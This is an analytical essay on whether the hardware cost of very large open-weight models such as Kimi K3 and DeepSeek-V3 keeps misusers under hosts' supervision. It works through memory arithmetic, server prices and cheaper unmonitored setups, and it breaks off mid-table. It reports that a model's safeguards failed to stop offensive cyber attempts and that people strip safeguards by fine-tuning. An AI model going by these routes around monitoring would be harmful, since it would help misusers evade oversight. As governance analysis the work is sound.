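# Hardware requirements of large open-weight models as a limit on misuse

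## The claim that size limits misuse

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. American developers generally keep the weights of their most capable models on private servers, so customers can send questions but can't download the model. Meta helped popularise the release of language model weights with Llama in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (July 2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek drew new attention to the practice in early 2025.

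Some open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the newsletter Interconnected put the download at 1.56 terabytes. Models of this size normally run on servers with many graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Few people own such a server, so many use a host, or inference provider, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. A host can refuse customers, filter their requests and change its rules long after the weights are released. The claim is that size therefore limits misuse, because people who cannot run the model themselves have to use it through a host that can monitor and stop them.

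*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk of malicious use lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving the largest open-weight models or fine-tuning them (training them further to change how they behave) takes substantial computing power and expertise. The framework, produced jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases large open-weight models, offers no measurements to support this point. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, made a looser version of the argument in a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025). She said the expense of running a model like Meta's Llama 405B may keep out some researchers, but it also keeps out some harmful actors.

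Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different argument about unequal hardware in 2024. In a passage that TIME quoted, he wrote that governments and institutions with more computing power would be able to check bad actors with less. Under this argument, small actors run the model and larger ones police the results. The claim that size limits misuse is stronger, because it requires that small actors never run the model in private.

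Whether size limits misuse matters to governments deciding whether to restrict open models. Shortly before Kimi K3's weights were released, British and American government testers reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. If a model's refusals do not stop an attacker, any limit has to come from outside the model. Meanwhile, the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and dozens of companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions. An official who thinks size already keeps most misusers under supervision has less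 reason to restrict a release.

### Three ways of running a model

Using a host is the simplest arrangement. The customer opens an account, sends text over the internet and usually pays per token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The host's computers run the model, so every request and answer passes through them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that such a service can authenticate its users, limit how much they send and block them at any time. It can also hold them to an acceptable-use policy, the contract terms that say what a customer may not do, and verify their identities through know-your-customer checks.

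The alternative is self-hosting, which means running downloaded weights on machines that one owns or rents. Solaiman and colleagues use the term for both, which is sensible for many purposes, but the difference matters for misuse. A customer who rents a server controls its software, including any model, but the machine belongs to a cloud company that has an account and a payment on file, can meter the computing and can close the account. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) separates two kinds of monitoring. Where the cloud company itself serves the model, an automated system could inspect selected logs for signs of misuse. Otherwise the company might look for unusual patterns of computing, but it is uncertain whether misuse would stand out from other heavy workloads. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examines further checks for companies that sell computing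 power, including verifying customers' identities and classifying the types of jobs they run.

When people run a model on their own machine, there is no company between them and the model. The developer may have a record of the download, since many developers ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy first. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, observes that these steps can record who obtains a model but cannot constrain what that person does with it.

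| Way of running the model | Who controls the software | Who else can see the use | Who can stop the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a host | The host | The host sees requests and answers | The host, at any time |
| On a rented server | The customer | The cloud company sees the account and the amount of computing, and ordinarily not the text | The cloud company, by closing the account |
| On a machine the user owns | The user | Nobody | Nobody, short of seizing the machine |

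A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the standard account of why misuse of models with widely available weights is hard to monitor. People can run these models on their own machines or on rented cloud capacity without sharing any data with the developer. Health and finance companies want this confidentiality, but it also protects people writing malware. NTIA therefore concluded that open weights limit the capacity to monitor misuse, compared with models available only through a website or a developer's programming interface. It also noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which it thought relevant to whether legal takedown requests could work. This is an early, cautious point related to the claim that size limits misuse, but it concerns where models are likely to run and does not address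 who could run them elsewhere.

### What the developer loses and the host keeps

Moonshot was the only host of Kimi K3 for eleven days in July 2026. During that time, it could have added a filter, banned a customer or withdrawn the model, and it did stop accepting new subscriptions when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, these measures could affect only people who still used Moonshot's own service.

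Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the change with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies would have kept working. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but people who prefer the uncorrected one will not install it. The developer also cannot rely on filters shipped with the weights, because anyone with the model can easily switch them off. Removing the files from the main download sites makes them harder to find, but people who have copies can share them by other means. Mistral AI, a French developer,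 released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that NTIA describes as designed to evade control by any one party.

A company that hosts an open-weight model can block a new form of abuse for all its customers at once, as soon as the day after discovering it. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, they argue that the same weights become a different service at each company, with its own prices, limits and safety filters, and that the service changes over time.

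Of the 29 providers that Li and colleagues observed, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. A customer refused by one company may therefore have 22 others to try, and they don't have to apply the same rules. The developer can recover some influence through its licence. Moonshot requires any company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3 commercially. When the weights came out, Willison (2026) found seven providers already serving the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Such agreements give Moonshot influence over large hosts, but not over a private person with a copy.

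### Available and accessible

Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model being available, meaning that its developer has released it, and being accessible, meaning that a given person can use it in practice. Accessibility depends on resources (hardware and money), technical usability (whether there is an interface that a non-specialist can manage) and utility (for example, whether the model works in the person's language). A very large open-weight model can therefore be accessible to few people even though it is available worldwide.

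But hosts exist to remove that obstacle. Someone who could never assemble the servers can pay a host for a few thousand tokens, so the hardware barrier prevents them from running a private copy but does little to stop them from using the model's abilities. Solaiman's talk illustrates how much convenience matters with the case of an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT. The model's weights were closed, but anyone could use it through a chat window. So if size limits misuse, it does so by steering people towards a supervised service, and the protection is limited by how well that service is supervised.

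### The five conditions

Spelled out, the claim needs five things to be true of a person who wants to do harm with a large open-weight model:

1. They cannot run the model on a machine they own.
2. They cannot rent a server and run it there unobserved.
3. They therefore use a host.
4. The host has rules against what they are doing, detects breaches, and can tighten both the rules and the detection.
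5. No smaller model would serve the same purpose.

Whether someone can run the model at home depends partly on how long they are willing to wait for its output. A misuser may accept a slow machine, or a copy made smaller by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits but somewhat reduces quality. Whether they can rent hardware depends on what cloud companies require of customers and what those companies can observe. Someone who can do neither won't necessarily use a host that prohibits misuse. They might give up, which is consistent with the claim, or find a host that accepts customers others turn away. Even when a host has rules against misuse, they do little unless someone notices when a customer breaks them.

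The condition about smaller models is easy to overlook because it does not concern the large model itself. A model does not need trillions of parameters to write a convincing scam email. Developers also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Solaiman and colleagues mention distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 that perform relatively well, including one small enough for a personal computer. If a small model is enough for a given misuse, the large model's size does not prevent it. Tse and colleagues judge a release by what it adds to tools that people already have, so by their standard releasing the large model would do little extra harm in such cases.

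Modest doubts about each condition add up. If four of the conditions each held for four misusers in five, independently of one another, all four would hold for only about two in five (0.8 to the fourth power is 0.41). This calculation omits the step to using a host, which follows largely from the two before it. The four-in-five figure is invented, and the independence is unrealistic because an organisation that can buy servers can also rent them. An average over all misusers is therefore not much use, and it is better to consider one kind of misuser at a time.

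### Four kinds of misuser

Tse and colleagues sort actors by technical means, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks, to skilled developers with a single server, to professional teams, to organisations with resources comparable to a model developer's. A slightly different division is more useful here, because whether hardware stops an actor depends as much on money and fear of exposure as on skill.

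Casual users, such as harassers or curious teenagers, have an ordinary computer, little expertise and almost no budget. The price of hardware and the work of setting up a server both stop them from running a large model themselves. Their realistic choices are a hosting service or a small model, and a refusal may be enough to end the attempt.

For criminals with modest budgets, such as fraudsters or lone hackers, buying the equipment costs too much relative to the likely gain, but renting it for a few hours may not. Their main difficulty in renting is getting an account and a means of payment that cannot be traced to them. Whether size limits misuse by this group therefore depends on whether they can rent servers without being identified.

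Criminal enterprises and well-funded extremist organisations can buy machines or rent them through a front company, and can hire engineers. A model's size hinders these groups more than it stops them, because running a large model takes more time and staff and leaves more traces for investigators to find.

States have data centres that can run large models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second rater checked only seven of them. This finding is unlikely to change, though, because the controls work through whoever operates the model, and a state that hosts its own model is both operator and user. Ansari finds the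 controls ready only where the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A state also may not need released weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret.

Tse and colleagues warn that a capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and release the result for ordinary users to download and run. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. The warning applies fully to small models, but a stripped copy of a very large model needs much the same servers as the original. A casual user can therefore download the copy but lack the hardware to run it, unless somebody hosts it for them.

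## Working out the hardware a model needs

Whether someone can run a large model on a machine they own depends mainly on memory. A GPU works quickly only with numbers in its own memory, so a server normally needs enough GPU memory for all of the model's weights, plus room for what the model produces as it works. The estimate has three terms:

memory needed = (total parameters × bytes per parameter) + KV cache + working overhead

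A byte is eight bits and a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, so the first term is easy to calculate. A billion parameters take up 2 GB at 16 bits each, 1 GB at 8 bits and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. Developers choose the precision when they release a model and usually state it on the model card, the page that describes the model on a download site. Quantized copies that other people make need less memory.

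The size of the KV cache depends on how people use the model. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The text passes through a stack of layers, and in most models every layer calculates two sets of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. Recalculating them for the whole text at every step would be very slow, so the server stores them in memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model then has to calculate the key and value of only the newest token. The cache takes up more memory with every token the model reads or writes. Each conversation needs its own cache, so the total also grows in proportion to the number of conversations a server handles at once, as *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for AI servers, points out.

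Working overhead is everything else in the GPUs' memory, including half-finished calculations, data moving between GPUs and the serving software itself. No formula gives its exact size. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide to running that model with the open-source serving program vLLM, sets the program to use 95% of each GPU's memory, leaving 5% unavailable. The guide's estimate of the minimum memory for Kimi K3, made before Moonshot published the model's files, was 1,680 GB. That is exactly 20% more than the 1,400 GB that 2.8 trillion 4-bit parameters would occupy. For a single user, a sensible first guess at the memory needed is the size of the weights plus 10 to 20%. If that total is close to a server's capacity, only a test can show whether the model fits.

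### Why a mixture-of-experts model must store every parameter

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model stores many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Developers therefore publish two sizes for such a model: the number of parameters the server must store (total parameters) and the number used to process each token (active parameters).

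DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The model has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 256 experts of about 44 million parameters each. In each of these layers, a small component called a router scores the 256 experts for the current token and picks the best eight. One further expert in the layer handles every token. The experts that the router chooses among hold about 654 billion of the model's parameters.

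The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so nobody can tell in advance which experts a reply will need. DeepSeek trained the model to spread the work evenly by adjusting the router's scores whenever an expert received too many or too few tokens. If the choices were perfectly even and independent, each expert would handle one token in 32, and about 96% of the experts would be used at least once within 100 tokens. Real choices are less random, since neighbouring tokens may be sent to the same experts, but a server still has to keep every expert ready. It can keep some in ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower.

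The mixture-of-experts design reduces the amount of calculation. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be fast for its size while needing as much memory as a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

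### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. A common server of the time had eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), confirms that the 16-bit model does not fit on one such server. Meta's engineers ran it on 16 GPUs in two servers, with some of the layers on each server and the results passing from one to the other. A misuser who has to do the same needs a second server, a fast link between the two and the skill to set them up.

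At 8 bits the weights would take 405 GB and fit on one machine. Meta's own 8-bit version is larger because Meta converted most of the feed-forward parameters, which make up about four-fifths of the model, but left the attention parameters and all of the first and last layers at 16 bits. The layer sizes in Meta's report imply a total of about 490 GB, which still fits in the machine's 640 GB.

The same report contains the numbers needed for the KV cache. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Each layer has 128 attention heads, which are parallel units that relate a token to earlier ones, and every 16 heads share one key and one value, so that a layer stores eight of each per token. A key or value consists of 128 numbers, and at 16 bits each number takes two bytes. The cache for one token is therefore:

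2 (key and value) × 126 layers × 8 shared heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

This is about 516 kilobytes (KB) per token, the figure Zhao and colleagues also give. Llama 3.1 405B can handle about 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel, and a conversation of that length needs 66 GB of cache in addition to the 810 GB for the weights. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the same total for the cache. Without the sharing between heads, the cache would be 16 times larger, and one such conversation would need more than 1,000 GB, which is more than the weights take up.

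With one full-length conversation, the 16-bit model needs about 876 GB in total before overhead, and Meta's 8-bit version needs about 556 GB. The 8-bit version leaves 84 GB free on the 640 GB server. One person could work with that, but a second full-length conversation would leave only about 18 GB for overhead.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with its weights at 8 bits, so its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 GB. Eight 80 GB GPUs fall just 31 GB short of that, so the model needs a server with more memory. Eight Nvidia H200s, with 141 GB each, provide 1,128 GB, which leaves ample room.

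DeepSeek reduced the KV cache by a different method, multi-head latent attention. Instead of storing separate keys and values, each layer compresses them into a single list of 512 numbers that all the heads share, with 64 more numbers to record the token's position. When the model needs the keys and values, it reconstructs them from this list. The calculation therefore has no factor of two for keys and values, and no factor for the number of heads:

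(512 + 64) numbers × 61 layers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

The cache takes about 70 KB per token, roughly a seventh of what Llama's takes. A 128,000-token conversation adds 9 GB, bringing the total to about 680 GB before overhead. For one user, nearly all the memory goes to the weights, and long conversations add little. This helps anyone running the model privately for long tasks, such as working through a large body of stolen documents, as much as it helps a legitimate business.

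### Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card (*Kimi K3*, Hugging Face) lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion active parameters, and 896 experts, of which the model uses 16 for each token. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) gives the same total and active parameter counts for the successor, released in November 2026, so the hardware calculation should be much the same for both models.

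Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at low precision and released it in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per parameter. At that size, its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 GB, but the download is 1,560 GB. The cloud company Hyperstack, which added up the files on its own servers, attributes part of the difference to the scaling factor that MXFP4 stores for each block of parameters. The standard format uses one byte for every 32 parameters, or about 88 GB for the whole model. Most of the rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at 16 bits, since a user who compared deployment guides on Hugging Face describes the files as a mixture of 4-bit and 16-bit. The full download works out to about 4.5 bits per parameter.

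File size also only approximates how much memory the weights take up. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's account of running the model on two linked servers, reports 102.75 GB of weights on each GPU. The total is 1,644 GB, about 5% more than the download, perhaps because some GPUs hold copies of the same parts. The servers had 2,256 GB of GPU memory in total, so the model should have fitted with either of the serving programs the user tried. However, vLLM hit a memory fault while loading the weights, and the user got the model working with SGLang instead.

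Long conversations require even less additional memory with Kimi K3 than with DeepSeek-V3. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The other 69 use a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a fixed-size summary with every token. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the summary in one layer takes about as much memory as the ordinary cache for a few thousand tokens. Moonshot's model card does not list the size of the growing cache. If each of the 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token, as in DeepSeek-V3, the cache takes about 28 KB per token, and a conversation of the maximum length, just over a million tokens, needs about 29 GB. The same conversation with Llama's design would need 541 GB.

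### The smallest server and its price

Standard AI servers have eight GPUs, but their total memory varies greatly between generations. Exxact, a hardware reseller, lists 1.4 terabytes (TB; 1 TB is 1,000 GB) for Nvidia's DGX B200 and 2.3 TB for the DGX B300. Kimi K3 is too large for the B200 machine but fits on the B300, whose GPUs have 288 GB each, according to Supermicro's *SYS-422GS-NB3RT-ALC* datasheet. SGLang's developers have tested the model on the B300 machine, according to their *Kimi K3* guide. vLLM's instructions also cover a server with eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs, and Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips.

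| Model and precision | Weights | KV cache per token | KV cache for 128,000 tokens | Smallest standard Nvidia server | US purchase price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 810 GB | 516 KB | 66 GB | 8 × H200 (1,128 GB) | At most about $550,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 405 GB in theory, about 490 GB in Meta's version | 516 KB | 66 GB | 8 × H100 (640 GB) | At most about $550,000 |
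| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 671 GB | 70 KB | 9 GB | 8 × H200 (1,128 GB) | At most about $550,000 |
| Kimi K3, about 4.5 bits | 1,560 GB | About 28 KB (estimate) | About 4 GB (estimate) | 8 × B300 (2,304 GB) | About $550,000 |

The B300 server price comes from industry sources who spoke to Reuters in April 2026. The Reuters report, published in The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, gave an American price of about $550,000, up from about $500,000 in late 2025. The table also uses the B300 price as a ceiling for the three smaller configurations. H100 and H200 servers should cost less because they are older and have less memory. If they cost more, a buyer could choose a B300 server instead, which would hold any of these models.

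Later reports suggest that the American price has stayed near this level or risen somewhat. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found sellers asking up to $3.4 million in late November, five to six times the American price. That implies about $570,000 to $680,000 in the United States. The price will likely rise further, since Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reported that many servers with Nvidia's AI chips would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of a memory chip shortage.

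A small buyer may also pay well above the usual price. Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300* listing offered one machine for €1,161,141 before tax, about twice the price Reuters reported. In China, where American export rules prohibit the sale of these servers, the price was about $1 million in April. The Next Web (2026) attributed the premium to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese AI companies. Ferreira's report suggests that the rules have made the machines expensive there, but that a buyer in Shenzhen can still find one easily by asking the right person.

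A server costs about $550,000, so buying one is realistic only for well-funded groups and states. But that price is for running the model at full speed from GPU memory, which some misusers don't need. In September 2026, a desktop machine with 748 GB of memory, most of it slower than GPU memory, went on sale for about $91,100, according to TechRadar's *Supermicro just launched a $93,000 AI desktop*.

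### Why hosts use more than the minimum

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more linked accelerators, according to Hyperstack, although eight are enough to run it. The recommendation is for companies that serve many customers at once, which need the extra hardware for memory and speed.

A host serving many users at once needs most of its memory for KV caches. Suppose it has 1,000 conversations in progress, each 20,000 tokens long. With DeepSeek-V3, the caches take about 1,400 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. With Llama 3.1 405B, they take over 10,000 GB. A private user with one conversation of that length needs a cache of 1.4 GB for DeepSeek-V3 or about 10 GB for Llama.

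This also helps explain why vLLM's developers write that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one B300 server, even though its files leave more than 700 GB free. With compressed caches like DeepSeek's and Kimi K3's, splitting each layer across eight GPUs generally leaves every GPU with its own copy of the cache, so a 29 GB cache would take up about 230 GB. The server could then handle only two or three conversations of the maximum length at once. Storing the cache at 8 bits, as vLLM's instructions specify, would roughly double that number. One person could work comfortably within this limit, but a commercial service would have to turn away most of its customers.

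Speed depends on how many tokens the server can process together. To produce one token, a GPU has to read the weights of the experts involved from its memory, which usually takes longer than the calculation itself. If several conversations need the same expert at once, the GPU can read its weights once for all of them. Zhao and colleagues treat about 32 tokens per expert as a good balance. In DeepSeek-V3, where each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, giving every expert 32 tokens takes 1,024 tokens at a time. A conversation normally supplies one new token at each step, so the host needs around a thousand simultaneous conversations to reach that number.

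DeepSeek's own service uses far more hardware than anyone needs to run the model privately. The company's report describes a minimum unit of 32 GPUs for processing customers' prompts and another of 320 for generating answers. Each of the 320 holds a single expert from each layer, and the busiest experts are held on more than one GPU. The GPUs were H800s with 80 GB each, so the two units together had about 28,000 GB of memory for a 671 GB model. This arrangement makes each answer cheaper, which is how a host can charge so little per token.

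Some setups fall between the bare minimum and a full commercial service. The cloud company Lambda spreads one copy of Kimi K3 over 16 GPUs. vLLM's developers measured 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 GPUs, and 370 when a small helper model predicted several tokens at a time for Kimi K3 to check.

The right hardware figure for judging a release depends on the misuse. Someone who wants help with one cyberattack or one weapon design needs only one or a few conversations, so the right measure is the minimum hardware that can run the model. A fraud operation that wants to write to thousands of victims at the same time needs something closer to a hosting provider's equipment, unless it can spread the work over days.

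### Common errors

Counting only the active parameters makes the hardware barrier look far lower than it is. This gives 37 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and about 58 GB for Kimi K3, and either would fit on a single 80 GB GPU. The memory actually needed is about 18 and 27 times larger, respectively. The mistake is easy to make because announcements often display the active parameter count prominently, and because that count determines how much calculation each token takes.

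Ignoring the released precision usually overstates the hardware a model needs. *FengHuang* correctly calculates that DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would take over 1.34 TB at 16 bits, but DeepSeek released the model at 8 bits, and *FengHuang* notes that this halves the requirement. Using the 16-bit figure would suggest that the model needs two H200 servers instead of one. For Kimi K3, assuming 16 bits gives 5,600 GB, which would take three B300 servers.

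Even with the right precision, an estimate from the nominal number of bits can be too inaccurate to rely on when the result is close to a server's capacity. Kimi K3's files do not fit on an eight-GPU B200 server, although at exactly 4 bits per parameter the model would take 1,400 GB and would seem just to fit. vLLM's developers give 16 GPUs as the minimum for that generation. Adding up the file sizes on the download page is safer, and anyone can do it without downloading the files.

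Hosting companies sometimes present a recommendation as a requirement. GMI Cloud states in its *Kimi K3* article that self-hosting requires 64 or more accelerators, then attributes the number to Moonshot's recommendation for production use. At the American price for B300 servers, 64 GPUs would cost about $4.4 million, eight times the cost of the smallest server that runs the model. An official who relied on the larger figure would wrongly conclude that many criminal enterprises could not afford the equipment. DeepSeek's phrase "minimum deployment unit" can lead to the same mistake, because it refers to the smallest efficient building block of a commercial service.

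People can also mistake a model's maximum conversation length for a hardware requirement. A person running the model can set a lower limit when starting the server, and many harmful tasks need only a few thousand tokens. With Llama 3.1 405B, a limit of 8,000 tokens reduces the cache from 66 GB to about 4 GB.

Finally, the number of GPUs a model needs depends on how much memory each one has. An eight-GPU server can have 640 GB or 2,304 GB of memory, depending on the GPU, and Kimi K3 runs on eight Nvidia B300s but needs sixteen B200s. A rule or risk assessment that describes the barrier as "an eight-GPU server" should also state the memory.

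## Checking whether cheaper, slower machines will do

A server that holds Kimi K3 in GPU memory costs about $550,000, and much of that money pays for speed. Someone who wants only a few answers and is willing to wait can keep the weights in slower memory that costs less per gigabyte. An estimate based only on GPU servers therefore overstates what a private user has to spend.

### Where else the weights can go

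Stronger quantization shrinks the model itself. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares several smaller versions of V3 and of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same size. The usual "4-bit" version keeps some sensitive parts at higher precision, so it averages 4.8 bits per parameter and takes up about 404 GB, compared with 671 GB at 8 bits. At an average of 2.7 bits, the model needs about 226 GB. The team published its own 3-bit versions, so other people can use them without knowing how to make them.

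Ordinary computer memory, which serves the main processor (CPU), can also hold the weights. In March 2023 Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a free program that ran Meta's first Llama models this way (Lee, Li and Widder, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, 2026). Newer programs split a mixture-of-experts model between GPU memory and ordinary memory. GPU memory holds the parts that every token uses, such as the attention layers, while ordinary memory holds the experts, which the CPU runs. Wang, Hou and colleagues built such a system with two AMD server processors, 1,152 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards (*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, 2026).

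Some desktop computers have a large pool of memory that the CPU and GPU share. Apple sells the Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of this memory, which its M5 Ultra chip can read at 1.2 TB per second. The machine weighs eight pounds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*. Apple (2026) advertises it for running AI locally, so buying one is unlikely to look suspicious.

If one machine has too little memory, a user can link several. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* describes running a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 on eight Mac minis with 64 GB of memory each. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) linked four Mac Studios and ran Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters.

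The most extreme arrangement leaves most of the model on a laptop's internal drive. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with about 750 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The laptop keeps about 8 GB of constantly used weights in memory and loads experts from the drive as the router selects them.

### The speed limit for one user

For a single conversation, reading the active parameters from memory is usually the slowest step. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

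tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

The table applies this formula to a machine that reads 500 GB per second, with each model at exactly 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter.

| Model | Memory for all weights | Data read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 203 GB | 203 GB | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 27 |
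| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 52 GB | 10 |

Kimi K3's files average about 4.5 bits per parameter, which would lower its limit to between 8 and 9 tokens per second.

DeepSeek-V3 needs more memory than Llama 3.1 405B but can generate text about eleven times as fast. Kimi K3 needs seven times as much memory as Llama and can still generate text about four times as fast. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a user must buy, while the number of active parameters determines how fast that memory has to be. A dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need at least 2.8 seconds per token on this machine, or nearly an hour for a 1,200-token answer. Kimi K3 could produce an answer of that length in a little over two minutes.

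Mixture-of-experts designs therefore weaken the hardware barrier for a patient single user, even though the models are larger in total. The user can buy a large amount of slow memory instead of fast memory, which is more expensive. Wang and colleagues put ordinary server memory at about $3 per GB and GPU memory at about $30, although the price of ordinary memory has since risen steeply. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who present the design as an advantage for personal use, wrote in 2025 that the complete DeepSeek-V3 could run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000.

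The limit applies when the processor reads the weights once for every token. A small helper model, like the one that sped up Kimi K3 in vLLM's tests, can get around this by guessing several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. DeepSeek-V3 has a built-in component for this purpose. *SpecOffload* (Zhuge, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept a helper model on the GPU and the main model's weights in ordinary memory, and processed batches of text 2.54 times as fast as the best existing system. The tests used older, smaller mixture-of-experts models from Mistral. The gain may be smaller for one conversation with a newer model, because each guessed token can require different experts.

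### Measured speeds

Real machines reach roughly half to two-thirds of the limit. The table compares measurements with the formula, using 4.8 bits per parameter for the server's 4-bit version.

| Machine and memory bandwidth | Model | Limit (tokens per second) | Measured (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' server, 1,228 GB/s | DeepSeek-R1, 8-bit | 33 | 21.5 |
| The same server | DeepSeek-R1, 4-bit | 55 | 28 |
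| The same server | Kimi K2, 8-bit | 38 | 22.4 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra, 800 GB/s | DeepSeek-V3, 4-bit | 43 | Over 20 |

Hardware Corner, the source of the Mac result, reported that memory use peaked at 466 GB with 16,000 tokens of text. The server's limit is only approximate because its graphics cards hold some of the weights in their own faster memory. Wang and colleagues expect a server with slower memory to lose speed roughly in proportion, so an assessor can scale their results to a cheaper machine.

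Software also makes a large difference to speed. On the same server with the same 4-bit model, a version of llama.cpp generated 14 tokens per second, KTransformers 22, and Wang and colleagues' program 28. Tests with old software can therefore understate how fast the same machine will be a year later.

Linking machines always adds memory, but it does not always add speed. EXO Labs measured 5.4 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.9 for Llama 3.1 405B on its eight Mac minis. DeepSeek-V3 was about six times as fast, compared with eleven times in the formula. Geerling found that llama.cpp, which gives each computer different layers, ran slower as he added machines. Another program, Exo, ran faster, using a faster method of moving data between the Macs. With Exo, Kimi K2 Thinking generated about 30 tokens per second on all four Macs.

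Li's laptop was far slower, generating 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second on short requests. At those rates, a 500-token answer takes 12 to 40 minutes.

The formula also leaves out the time the model needs to process the user's text. As Willison explains, this stage depends more on computing power than on bandwidth because the processor can handle many tokens at once. Macs have comparatively little computing power, so EXO Labs paired one with Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with nearly four times the Mac's computing power but a third of its bandwidth. The Spark processed the prompt and the Mac generated the answer. Wang and colleagues' server can process 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds by streaming weights through one graphics card, while Li's laptop took more than five minutes to process 3,764.

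### How much quality quantization costs

A slow machine is little use to a misuser if the compressed model gives bad answers. Zhao, Shen and colleagues tested DeepSeek models on nine sets of questions covering competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH 500), programming (MBPP, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench), difficult science (GPQA), and general knowledge in English and Chinese (MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval). The table shows how far each model's weighted average score fell compared with the 8-bit original.

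| Version and average bits per parameter | DeepSeek-V3 | V3, March 2025 update | DeepSeek-R1 |
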